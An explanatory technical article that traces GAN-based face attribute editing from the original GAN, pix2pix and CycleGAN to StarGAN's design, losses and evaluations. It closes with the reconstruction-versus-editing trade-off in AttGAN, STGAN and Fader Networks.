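# StarGAN and the editing of single attributes in photographs

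## What it takes to change one attribute of a photograph

Attribute editing is the task of changing one labelled feature of a photograph, such as hair colour, age or expression, while leaving the rest of the picture as it was. A typical edit gives a dark-haired woman blond hair. By the end of 2017, researchers had generative adversarial networks (GANs) that could do this for faces outside their training data. *StarGAN* (2017), by Choi, Choi and colleagues, presented a single model that could edit hair colour, gender, age and expression.

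Editors that take instructions in ordinary language have largely replaced GANs for editing photographs. The GANs are still worth studying because their designers wrote each thing they wanted from an edit into the training as a separate numerical penalty, or *loss*, with its own weight, so anyone can raise one weight and measure what gets worse.

### No correct answer to train on

Ordinary supervised learning generally does not apply to editing one attribute of a photograph, because it trains a network by penalising the difference between its output and the correct result. For the blond-hair request, the correct result would be a photograph of the same woman at the same instant, in the same light and with the same half-smile, but with blond hair. No such photograph exists. He, Zuo and colleagues noted in *AttGAN* (2017) that it is difficult or even impossible to collect labelled images of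 one person with varying attributes.

Having many photographs of each person does not help much. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, the dataset behind most of the early face editors. It holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities (Saxena and Teli, *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2021), or about twenty per person. If an actress dyed her hair between two premieres, CelebA may well contain photographs from before and after. But the pose, dress, lighting and year will have changed too, and a network that learned from the pair would learn to change all of them.

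CelebA does offer labels. A professional labelling company marked every image yes or no on 40 attributes, from "Eyeglasses" and "Blond Hair" to "Young", "Male" and "Attractive". Choi and colleagues define an *attribute* as a meaningful feature of an image, such as hair colour, and an *attribute value* as one setting of it, such as blond. A *domain* is the set of all images that share one attribute value. The blond photographs in CelebA form one domain and the black-haired ones another, so changing the woman's hair colour means moving her picture from one domain to the other. Researchers call this image-to-image translation.

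Some of these labels are much better defined than others. The classifier that Liu, Luo and colleagues trained on CelebA agreed with the labels on 99% of test images for eyeglasses and 95% for blond hair, but on only 68% for "Big Lips" and 66% for "Oval Face". The classifier's own errors may explain part of that gap, but two labellers probably wouldn't often agree on what counts as an oval face. An editing model can hardly learn to produce an attribute that its training data leaves vague.

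### Two networks in competition

Without correct answers, training needs some other signal, and a usable one is whether the output could pass for a real photograph. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, found a way to learn that judgement instead of programming it. They trained two networks against each other. The *generator*, G, turns random noise z into an image. The *discriminator*, D, receives an image x, either a real one or one of the generator's, and outputs the probability that it is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Formally, the two networks play a game over one quantity:

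$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. Training alternates between one or more steps on the discriminator, which push the sum up, and a step on the generator, which pushes it down. The generator improves because the discriminator's errors indicate which changes to the image would make it more convincing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity the game has a single optimum, at which the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Real networks have no such guarantee, and one common failure is collapse, in which the generator maps many different inputs to nearly the same output.

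In this first form, a GAN gives its user no control over the output. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) added control by feeding a label to both networks, so that a user could request a particular handwritten digit. Another method, which Huang, Yu and Wang describe in *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018), attaches an extra classifier to the discriminator. This classifier predicts the generated image's label. If the label was "blond" and the classifier does not detect blond hair, training penalizes the generator. StarGAN uses such a classifier and also gives its generator the label.

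### From pairs to cycles

Editing a photograph requires a generator that starts from the photograph rather than from noise. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built pix2pix, a general system whose generator takes an image as input. They chose problems where pairs of images exist, such as a street map and an aerial photograph of the same streets, or a colour photograph and its black-and-white version. With pairs, one can simply penalise the pixel-by-pixel distance between the output and the true answer, but this produces blurry images. When several outputs are plausible, the guess that minimises the squared distance is their average, and an average of different sharp images is blurry. The adversarial loss corrects this because a blurry image is easy to tell from a photograph. The pix2pix objective therefore adds the two losses,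 with a weight of 100 on the pixel term.

Isola and colleagues tested each part by generating street scenes from label maps, in which every region carries a tag such as "road" or "car". They ran a recognition network over the results and counted the pixels that it classified correctly:

| Training penalty | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance only | 42% |
| Adversarial loss, discriminator sees output only | 22% |
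| Adversarial loss, discriminator sees input and output | 57% |
| Pixel distance plus adversarial loss with input and output | 66% |
| Real photographs | 80% |

The 22% figure matters most for face editing. When the discriminator was not given the input, the generator collapsed into producing nearly the same street for every label map, because a penalty for looking fake does not make the output depend on the input picture.

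The same paper argued for *skip connections*, links that pass early, detailed features of the input directly to the layers that draw the output. Most image-to-image networks compress the picture into a small, abstract summary and then rebuild it, which loses fine detail. The input and output usually share their edges, so it makes sense to let those edges bypass the compression. In a comparison on the street scenes, the network scored 55% with skip connections and 29% without them.

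None of this helps with the woman's hair without paired images. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for pairs. Its system, CycleGAN, needs only two sets of images, such as horses and zebras, or summer and winter views of Yosemite. If the sets are photographs of dark-haired and blond women, a discriminator for the blond set can check only whether an output looks like a photograph of a blond woman. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that infinitely many mappings would produce the right overall distribution. For example, a generator could match each dark-haired woman with an unrelated blond one and still pass the discriminator's check.

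Their remedy was to train a second generator, F, for the way back, and to require that the round trip return the original. They likened it to translating a sentence from English to French and back again, which should give the sentence one started with. The penalty is the *cycle-consistency loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

Here x is a dark-haired photograph, y is a blond one, and the double bars sum the absolute pixel differences. Zhu and colleagues gave this term ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. The second generator has to reconstruct the original dark-haired photograph from the blond version, so the blond version must contain whatever it needs to redraw this particular woman. The easiest way for the first generator to preserve that information about her face is to leave the face unchanged.

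That last step depends on what networks tend to learn, because the formula does not enforce it. A systematic swap of faces that F could undo exactly would also have zero loss. The loss also doesn't require the information to be visible to people, and later researchers found that CycleGAN sometimes hid it in the images. The method handles only two domains at a time, which is awkward for a dataset with 40 attributes.

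### Three demands and their measures

An edit has to change the requested attribute, keep everything else (identity, lighting, background) the same, and look real. He and colleagues built these three requirements into their model as separate losses. It is easy to satisfy any two of them. If the task is to make a dark-haired woman blond, returning the photograph untouched keeps everything else and looks real, but doesn't change her hair. Returning a stock photograph of a blond stranger gives real-looking blond hair on the wrong person. Painting the hair flat yellow changes the attribute and keeps the face, but looks fake.

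Actual failures are usually subtler. An earlier method, which He and colleagues describe, computed the average difference between the network's internal codes for faces with and without an attribute, then added that difference to the code for a new face. Adding blond hair this way always turned men into women, because most of the blond people in the training set were women.

Researchers score each demand separately, and they often add a score for variety.

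| What it checks | Measure | Meaning | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute changes | Attribute accuracy | Share of edited images in which an independent classifier finds the requested attribute | Higher |
| The rest stays | PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Size of the pixel errors against the full brightness range, in decibels | Higher |
| The rest stays | SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and local structure | Higher; 1 means identical |
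| The rest stays | Face-recognition similarity | How close two faces lie in the internal code of a face-recognition network | Higher |
| The result looks real | FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Statistical distance between a set of edited images and a set of real ones | Lower |
| Edits vary | LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Average perceived difference between several edits of one photograph | Higher |

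Attribute accuracy is only as reliable as the classifier used to measure it. The classifier that Liu, Ding and colleagues (2019) used to evaluate *STGAN*, a later face editor, averaged 94.5% accuracy across 13 attributes, so a gap of a point or two between strong editors may mean little. The classifier must also be different from any used in training, because the generator may have adapted to those.

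For ordinary 8-bit images, PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$, where e is the root-mean-square pixel error. At 20 decibels a typical pixel is off by about 25 brightness levels out of 255, and at 30 decibels by about 8. PSNR is hard to apply to the edit because the woman's hair is supposed to differ from the original, and there is no true blond photograph to compare the result with. Liu, Ding and colleagues instead request no change and compare the output with the input. That is a fair test of whether the network can reproduce a face, but it doesn't directly measure what happens to the face while the hair is changing, and the program that returns every photograph untouched would get a perfect score.

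PSNR and SSIM scores also fairly often fail to match human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little.

Face-recognition similarity can score a real edit, because it compares the person and ignores most of the pixels. DIAT, an older model that Choi and colleagues compare with StarGAN, also uses it in training, by penalising any shift in face-recognition features. The measure suits some attributes better than others. When Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a network only to tell people apart, it learned gender, race and age without any labels for them, but its top layer was relatively insensitive to attributes such as expressions and hats. So even a flawless ageing edit will probably lower the similarity score somewhat,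 while a flawless smile edit should barely change it.

For realism, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed FID. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network for classifying objects, and summarises the features of each set by a mean m and a covariance matrix C. With the subscript w for the real images, the distance is

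$$\|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to images, and the score rose steadily with the damage. But FID compares whole sets of images, so an editor that replaced every woman with a random blond stranger could do very well on it. Saxena and Teli add that networks like Inception respond more to texture than to shape, which would make FID penalize too lightly a face with convincing skin and a slightly wrong jaw.

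Zhang and colleagues developed LPIPS to improve on PSNR and SSIM. They collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Distances between the internal features of deep networks matched those judgements far better than the older formulas did. A low LPIPS distance means that two pictures look alike, but editing researchers mostly use the measure to assess variety. They make several blond versions of the same woman and average the LPIPS distances between every pair. A high average means the model produces varied results, while one near zero means it produces nearly the same hair each time. However, changes to the woman's face can raise the score just as changes to her hair can, so an editor that distorted her differently on every attempt would also score well.

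## StarGAN: one generator for many attributes

CycleGAN handles two domains at a time, so each direction of each pair needs its own generator, such as one for turning black hair blond and another for turning blond hair black. For k domains, that makes k(k − 1) generators. Four domains take twelve, as Choi and colleagues pointed out, and eight facial expressions would take 56.

Using a separate generator for each change also limits the data each one can learn from. A black-to-blond generator never trains on brown-haired faces, although it could learn just as much about noses and jaws from them. This matters most when photographs are scarce. The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) contains 4,824 photographs of 67 people making eight expressions, each with three directions of gaze and from three camera angles. Choi and colleagues put this at roughly 500 images per expression, so a model for two expressions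 can learn from about 1,000 images, and a model for all eight from about 4,000.

StarGAN replaces the pairwise translators with one generator, G(x, c), which takes a photograph x and a *target label* c, a vector specifying the attribute values the output should have. The name comes from the star shape of its diagram, in which every domain connects to a single hub. The method is not specific to faces. The *Supplementary Material for StarGAN* includes a model trained on landscapes in seven domains, one of photographs and six of artistic styles such as Monet, van Gogh and ukiyo-e, where pairwise translation would have needed 42 generators.

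### A label at every pixel

For their main experiments on CelebA, Choi and colleagues used labels with five yes-or-no entries, in the order black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male, young. A young black-haired woman has the label (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). To make her blond, the user gives the generator the target label (0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

A colour photograph consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. StarGAN turns each label entry into another grid of the same size, filled entirely with 0s or entirely with 1s, and stacks these grids on the photograph. A photograph of 128 by 128 pixels with five label entries becomes an input of eight channels. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of its input, seven pixels by seven in StarGAN's first layer, and copying the label to every pixel puts it in all of these neighbourhoods. If the label were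 only in one corner of the image, the network would need many layers to carry its information to the hair.

Some evidence supported putting the label in this early. In *Invertible Conditional GANs for image editing*, Perarnau, van de Weijer and colleagues (2016) tried five positions for the label in the generator of IcGAN, an earlier face model, and used a classifier to check the attributes of the resulting faces. The detected attributes matched the requested ones 90% of the time when the label entered at the input, 82% when it entered at the second or third layer, and 74% at the fourth. IcGAN's generator drew faces from a noise code instead of a photograph, so these numbers don't apply directly to StarGAN. But the reasoning probably does: a label that enters early passes through more layers that can combine it with everything else.

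The rest of StarGAN's generator follows CycleGAN's closely:

| Stage | Operation | Output for a 128 × 128 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Photograph and label channels | 128 × 128 × 8 |
| First layer | 7 × 7 convolution | 128 × 128 × 64 |
| Shrinking | Two 4 × 4 convolutions, each halving width and height | 64 × 64 × 128, then 32 × 32 × 256 |
| Middle | Six residual blocks | 32 × 32 × 256 |
| Enlarging | Two transposed convolutions, each doubling width and height | 64 × 64 × 128, then 128 × 128 × 64 |
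| Output | 7 × 7 convolution | 128 × 128 × 3 |

A residual block adds its result to its own input, so it only has to learn a correction. The middle stage still has the layout of a picture, with 256 numbers at each of 1,024 positions, while IcGAN compresses the whole face into 100 numbers plus the attribute labels. Choi and colleagues suspected that this difference explains why StarGAN kept people more recognisable than IcGAN. However, StarGAN has no skip connections, so fine details have to survive the shrinking, the six blocks and the enlarging to reach the output.

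This type of generator is also better at changing colours and textures than shapes. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes to the dogs. They thought the cause might be the generator's design, which they had tailored to changes of appearance. Hair colour is therefore among the easiest attributes for StarGAN to change.

### What the losses demand

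StarGAN's discriminator outputs a score, S, for how real an image looks and a probability, P, for each label. The discriminator receives only the image it is judging, without the original photograph or the target label. In pix2pix, leaving the input picture out of the discriminator let the generator ignore that picture too. So StarGAN needs other loss terms to make its output match the target label and the person in the original photograph.

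The *classification loss* ties it to the request. It comes in two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{real} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(c' \mid x)\right] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{edit} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(c \mid y)\right]$$

Here c′ is the photograph's own label, y = G(x, c) is the edited image, and E is the average over the training data. The discriminator minimises the version on the left, so it learns to label real photographs. The generator minimises the version on the right, so it has to produce images that the classifier assigns to the target label. The classifier never trains on generated images, because if it learned to label them blond whenever the target label was blond, it would soon assign the target label to any image the generator produced.

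The cycle-consistency loss ties the output to the person:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - G(y,c')\|_1\right]$$

CycleGAN requires a second generator to translate an image back to its original domain. StarGAN uses the same generator in both directions, first with the target label and then with the original label.

Together with an adversarial loss for realism, these terms make up the two objectives, with the discriminator minimising $\mathcal{L}_D$ and the generator minimising $\mathcal{L}_G$:

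$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{real} \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{edit} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{cyc}$$

Choi and colleagues gave the cycle-consistency loss a weight of 10 and the classification loss a weight of 1 in all their experiments.

None of these losses is enough to train an editor by itself. With only the adversarial loss, the generator could return the photograph unchanged or produce a picture of a stranger. With only the cycle-consistency loss, it could copy its input. With only the classification loss, it could produce any pattern of pixels that the classifier labels as blond hair, whether or not a person would see hair in it.

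Zhu and colleagues tested part of this with CycleGAN on street scenes, where they could check the answers. When they generated scenes from label maps with the cycle-consistency loss alone, a recognition network classified 22% of the pixels correctly, against 51% with the adversarial loss alone and 52% for the full model. In the opposite direction, from photographs to label maps, the model with only the adversarial loss ignored its input and drew the same map for every photograph. The average score barely reflected this failure. The model still got 53% of pixels right, against 58% for the full model, presumably because roads and buildings tend to appear in similar places in street scenes.

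The three losses together still leave the generator some freedom. When Zhu and colleagues turned Monet's paintings into photographs, CycleGAN often turned daytime into sunset, because the reverse translation could undo a change of tint. They fixed this with an identity mapping loss, which penalises a generator for changing an image that already belongs to the target domain. StarGAN has no *self-reconstruction loss* of this kind, which would penalise the generator for changing an image when no change is requested. Its cycle-consistency loss also lets the generator hide information in the translated image, as CycleGAN's does.

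### A steadier adversarial loss

In the original GAN, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. If the discriminator gets very good, it gives every generated image a probability near zero, and small improvements to the image hardly change that probability. The generator then has almost nothing to learn from. StarGAN avoids this with a method from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017).

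The Wasserstein distance treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting the mass moved times the distance. A discriminator can estimate it by giving each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. The distance is the largest gap it can open between the average scores of real and generated images. This works only if the score is not allowed to change too steeply as the image changes, since otherwise the discriminator could widen the gap without limit. An earlier version of the method enforced the rule by clipping the network's weights to a narrow range. Gulrajani and colleagues showed that clipping pushed the discriminator towards overly simple functions, and they penalised steepness directly instead. StarGAN's adversarial loss takes the same form:

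$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[S(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[S(y)\right] - 10\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\|\nabla S(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

The image x̂ is a random blend of a real photograph and a generated one. The last term, which has a weight of 10, penalises the discriminator whenever the slope of its score at x̂ differs from 1.

To test how much more stable this made training, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each with both methods on small images. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, an older measure of image quality and variety, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the new loss, none only with the standard loss, 42 with both, and 11 with neither.

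StarGAN adopted two more practices from that work. It updates the discriminator five times for every generator update, so that the discriminator's estimate of the distance is reasonably good before it is used to train the generator. The discriminator also has no normalisation layers. Gulrajani and colleagues had dropped batch normalisation because it makes each image's score depend on the others in the batch, while the penalty requires each image to be scored independently.

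### One training step

Suppose the young black-haired woman is in a batch of 16 photographs, each cropped and scaled to 128 by 128 pixels. The code that Choi and colleagues released shuffles the batch's own labels and uses them as targets, so she receives the label of some other photograph. If that photograph shows a young blond woman, the target label is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

Shuffling often changes several attributes at once. The *Supplementary Material for StarGAN* gives the example of a young brown-haired woman who gets the label of a young black-haired man. The shuffled labels also follow the make-up of CelebA. Most of the dataset's blond people are women, so the generator is rarely trained to make blond men.

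The generator's update then runs as follows:

1. The woman's photograph and the five target-label grids form the 8-channel input. The generator returns an edited image with three channels.
2. The discriminator shrinks the edited image to a grid of 2 by 2 positions. From these it computes four realism scores and five label probabilities.
3. The edited image goes back into the same generator, now with her original label (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The result should match the photograph that the step started with.
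4. The program adds up the three losses and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the sum. The discriminator stays fixed during this update.

The four realism scores come from a design called PatchGAN, in which each score is meant to depend on one patch of the image. At this size, the patches are so large that every score depends on the whole image.

Here is the generator's loss for this one photograph, with invented numbers for illustration. Suppose the discriminator's four scores average 0.5. The generator wants that average high, so it enters the loss as −0.5. Suppose also that the classifier gives these probabilities:

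| Label | Target | Probability (illustrative) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 0 | 0.10 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |
| Blond hair | 1 | 0.70 | −ln 0.70 = 0.36 |
| Brown hair | 0 | 0.20 | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| Male | 0 | 0.05 | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Young | 1 | 0.90 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |

The unrounded penalties add up to 0.84. Finally, suppose the photograph after the round trip differs from the original by 0.08 per value on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The total is

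$$\mathcal{L}_G = -0.5 + 1 \times 0.84 + 10 \times 0.08 = 1.14$$

The weights determine how the generator trades one loss against another. Reducing the round-trip error from 0.08 to 0.06 would lower the total by 0.20, and raising the probability of blond hair from 0.70 to 0.85 would lower it by almost the same amount. If the most convincing blond hair makes the original harder to recover, the generator will settle on a compromise, which a different weight on the cycle-consistency loss would shift. The code averages the pixel differences, whereas the formula sums them. Summed over all 49,152 values, an average error of 0.08 would come to nearly 4,000 and far outweigh the other losses.

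The realism score means little by itself, because the discriminator's loss depends on the gap between the scores for real and generated images. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

Choi and colleagues held back 2,000 CelebA photographs for testing and trained StarGAN on the rest in 20 passes. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. A larger model for 256×256-pixel images took a week.

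After training, editing needs only the generator. The released program copies the photograph's own label and changes one entry, or, for hair colour, sets the requested colour to 1 and the others to 0. To make the woman blond, the label must also correctly mark her as young and female, because a mistake in either entry amounts to a request to change her age or gender. The generator takes no random input, so a given photograph and label always produce the same picture, with only one version of blond hair. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes this limitation as a deterministic mapping for each domain.

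### Learning from two datasets

Choi and colleagues also wanted to change the expressions of the celebrities in CelebA. CelebA has no labels for anger or fear, and RaFD labels those expressions but not hair colour or age. This is a problem because the generator needs the complete original label to restore an edited CelebA photograph, including the expression label that CelebA lacks.

Writing zeros for the missing entries doesn't solve the problem, because zeros already have a meaning. Five zeros in the CelebA part of the label describe an older woman whose hair is not black, blond or brown. The generator needs some way to tell "no" from "unknown". StarGAN's answer is a *mask vector* m, which marks the part of the label that counts:

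$$\tilde{c} = [c_1, \ldots, c_n, m]$$

Each $c_i$ holds the labels of one dataset, and the mask m has a 1 for the dataset whose labels are valid. With CelebA first and RaFD second, m is (1, 0) for a CelebA label and (0, 1) for an RaFD label. Choi and colleagues' published command for joint training uses five CelebA labels and eight RaFD expressions. Together with the two mask entries, these make 15 label channels in addition to the photograph's three. The request for blond hair becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), then eight zeros, then (1, 0).

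During training, batches from the two datasets alternate. The discriminator predicts both sets of labels for every image but is penalised only for errors on the labels from that image's dataset. As a result, the generator is trained to change CelebA attributes only in CelebA photographs and expressions only in RaFD photographs, so no training step involves making a CelebA face look angry.

The joint model gave celebrities clear expressions, even though it had learned those expressions from other people's faces. A model trained only on RaFD produced blurry faces on grey backgrounds when given the same task. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the joint model's having also been trained to redraw CelebA photographs. They showed sample images but gave no scores, so it is hard to tell how often the joint model worked.

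They also tested whether the model used the mask. They requested an expression, which leaves all the CelebA entries at zero, but set the mask to (1, 0), which marks the CelebA part as valid. The model aged the face instead of producing the expression.

This result can be predicted from the label. With the wrong mask, the model treats the expression entry as unknown, and the zero under "young" specifies an old face. The same zeros also specify a woman with some other hair colour, though Choi and colleagues mention only the ageing.

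### The crowd's verdict

Choi and colleagues compared StarGAN with the earlier models DIAT, CycleGAN and IcGAN. *Deep Identity-Aware Transfer of Facial Attributes* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) presented DIAT, the model with the face-recognition penalty. DIAT trains a separate network for each target attribute. A later version also predicts which region of the picture an attribute affects and copies everything outside that region from the original. StarGAN has no such safeguard and redraws every pixel. IcGAN redraws a face from its short code with a new label.

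Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a photograph and four edited versions in random order, one from each model. They picked the best one based on realism, the quality of the attribute change and how well the edit preserved the person's identity. Choi and colleagues mixed in simple check questions to catch careless workers, which left 146 people in the study of single edits and 100 in the study of combined edits. Picking at random would give each model 25% of the votes.

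| Edit | DIAT | CycleGAN | IcGAN | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 9.3% | 20.0% | 4.5% | 66.2% |
| Gender | 31.4% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 39.1% |
| Age | 6.9% | 13.3% | 9.2% | 70.6% |
| Hair colour and gender | 20.4% | 14.0% | 18.2% | 47.4% |
| Hair colour and age | 15.6% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 61.5% |
| Gender and age | 18.7% | 11.2% | 20.3% | 49.8% |
| All three | 15.6% | 11.9% | 20.3% | 52.2% |

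StarGAN came first in all seven rows. Its share was below half in three of them, although Choi and colleagues wrote that it won a majority in all cases. Its lead is decisive for hair colour and age but under eight points for gender.

They argued that StarGAN's advantage is clearest in combined edits, because its random target labels train it to change several attributes together. The table supports this only partly. StarGAN's share rose when gender was combined with another attribute, but for hair colour and age together it was 61.5%, lower than for either one alone.

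DIAT and CycleGAN might struggle with combinations for a simpler reason. They had to make one edit after another, so any flaw in the first result became part of the input to the next. IcGAN can change all the attributes in one pass, and its share was higher for all three together than for any single one, which fits the idea that some of the difference comes from chaining edits.

The vote cannot show how well any of the models preserved identity. Workers gave a single answer covering three questions, so a sharp picture of a slightly different person could beat a blurry picture of the right one. The gender results are the hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues held that changing some attributes, including gender, inevitably alters identity, so workers may have disagreed about what preserving it would mean. DIAT had its best result on gender, perhaps because of its face-recognition loss, but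 a combined vote can't confirm that.

### Expressions and network size

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues trained all four models on RaFD and used them to turn neutral faces into the other seven expressions. They evaluated the results with a separate expression classifier instead of people. The classifier was 99.55% accurate on real photographs.

| Model | Expressions misclassified | Parameters |
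|---|---|---|
| DIAT | 4.10% | 7 × 52.6 million |
| CycleGAN | 5.99% | 14 × 52.6 million |
| IcGAN | 8.07% | 67.8 million |
| StarGAN | 2.12% | 53.2 million |
| Real photographs | 0.45% | |

StarGAN made about a third as many errors as CycleGAN. Choi and colleagues concluded that its expressions were the most realistic, but the test measured only whether a classifier could recognise them. StarGAN was trained with a loss that rewards recognisable expressions, while CycleGAN had no classification loss. The test classifier was a different network from StarGAN's own, but it was trained on the same set of photographs. Some of the gap may therefore reflect StarGAN's training loss.

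A model can score well on this test without preserving the person's identity. According to Choi and colleagues, IcGAN failed to do so and produced male faces, yet the classifier still detected the right expression in about 92% of its images.

The parameter counts are easier to interpret, and if anything they understate the saving. CycleGAN's 14 networks have about 736 million parameters in total but cover only the changes between neutral and the seven other expressions. Covering every change among the eight expressions would take about 2.9 billion. StarGAN covers all 56 directions with 53.2 million. Going by the published layer sizes, about 45 million of those are in the discriminator, so the generator, which does the editing, has only about 8.4 million.

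Choi and colleagues attributed StarGAN's sharper images to its training on all domains at once, which gave it four times as many RaFD photographs as a two-domain model. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. StarGAN also differs from Zhu and colleagues' published CycleGAN in its adversarial loss and its classifier. Training StarGAN on just two expressions would have shown how much the extra data contributed.

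These comparisons are now dated. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, became the foundation of many current text-to-image systems. But a gap in StarGAN's evaluation mattered for the face editors that came soon after it. The workers judged identity only as one of three criteria, and Choi and colleagues never measured it separately, although they could have scored it with a face-recognition network like the one in DIAT. They also didn't report how closely StarGAN reproduces a photograph when the target label specifies no change, and later researchers who measured this found that StarGAN did poorly.

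## AttGAN and STGAN: reconstruction against control

While developing the face editor STGAN, Liu and colleagues later tested StarGAN by giving it photographs of faces with each photograph's own label as the target, so the correct output was the photograph itself. They measured a PSNR of 22.80 decibels, which means that a typical pixel was off by about 18 brightness levels out of 255. A network can easily reduce this error by copying more of its input, but it then tends to edit less. The face editors AttGAN (2017) and STGAN (2019) show where this conflict comes from and how far a better design can ease it.

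### What the two reconstruction penalties measure

Without a true blond photograph of the dark-haired woman, the two usual penalties compare the original photograph with an attempt to reproduce it. StarGAN's cycle-consistency loss uses the round trip, G(G(x, c), c′). The self-reconstruction loss uses the output for the photograph's own label, c′:

$$\mathcal{L}_{self} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - G(x,c')\|_1\right]$$

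This loss penalises needless change, while the cycle-consistency loss penalises lost information. If the blond version has no trace of a mole on the woman's cheek, the generator can't put the mole back.

Neither the self-reconstruction loss nor the cycle-consistency loss measures the quality of the edited image G(x, c). The first doesn't include G(x, c), and the second uses it only as an intermediate step. A generator would have zero self-reconstruction loss if it copied the input perfectly when c = c′ but drew a different person for every other label. Another could turn the person's hair green and still have zero cycle-consistency loss, as long as it could restore the original image exactly.

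Researchers who study counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would look if one attribute had been different, measure these things separately. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses *composition* for how well a model reproduces the original when no change is requested, *effectiveness* for how well it produces the requested attribute, and *minimality* for how well it leaves everything else unchanged. Another measure, *reversibility*, corresponds to the round trip. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that returning every photograph unchanged gives a perfect score for both composition and reversibility, and describes a trade-off between effectiveness and each of those two measures.

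A large enough network could learn copying and editing as separate skills, so this trade-off is not necessary in principle. It arises because one set of weights has to do both jobs, and the network learns nothing about labels from copying. During self-reconstruction, the label is always the photograph's own. A photograph of a black-haired woman comes with the label "black hair", which adds nothing to what the image already shows, so the generator can reproduce the photograph perfectly while ignoring the label. It has to learn what labels mean from the other losses. Any route through the network that carries the woman's face to the output can also carry her black hair.

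### One weight in Fader Networks

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) described this problem in *Fader Networks*, a few months before StarGAN appeared. Their model's encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code and the attribute label. If the model is trained only to reconstruct photographs, the decoder learns to ignore the label, so changing the label afterwards has no effect.

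Their solution was to remove the attributes from the code. A second network tries to predict the attributes from the code, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If the code doesn't reveal whether the hair is black or blond, the decoder has to get the colour from the label. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x),c')\|_2^2 - \lambda \log P(1-c' \mid \mathrm{Enc}(x))\right]$$

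where P is the probability that the second network gives to the wrong attribute values. The whole trade-off sits in the weight λ. According to Lample and colleagues, a large λ limits how much information about the photograph the code can hold, which blurs the output. A small λ lets the decoder rely on the code instead of the label, which weakens the edits. They raised λ slowly from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, because without this gradual start the second term disrupted the encoder even at low values.

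The blur makes sense, because attributes such as gender aren't confined to one part of a face. An encoder that removes the signs of whether a photograph shows a man or a woman also has to remove details of the jaw, eyebrows and make-up, and the decoder then has to fill them in without that information.

Lample and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether images were real photographs and, separately, whether the attribute was present. The workers saw the images at only 64 by 64 pixels.

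| Attribute | Copies judged real | Edits judged real | Edits showing the requested attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 88.4% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| Smile | 75.2% | 31.4% | 97.1% |
| Glasses | 78.8% | 45.3% | 76.6% |

The smile edits almost always worked but usually looked fake, while the mouth edits looked much more natural but failed a third of the time. Three attributes are too few to establish a pattern, but good copies didn't guarantee good edits. For smiles and glasses, the share of images that passed as real fell by more than 30 percentage points between copying and editing.

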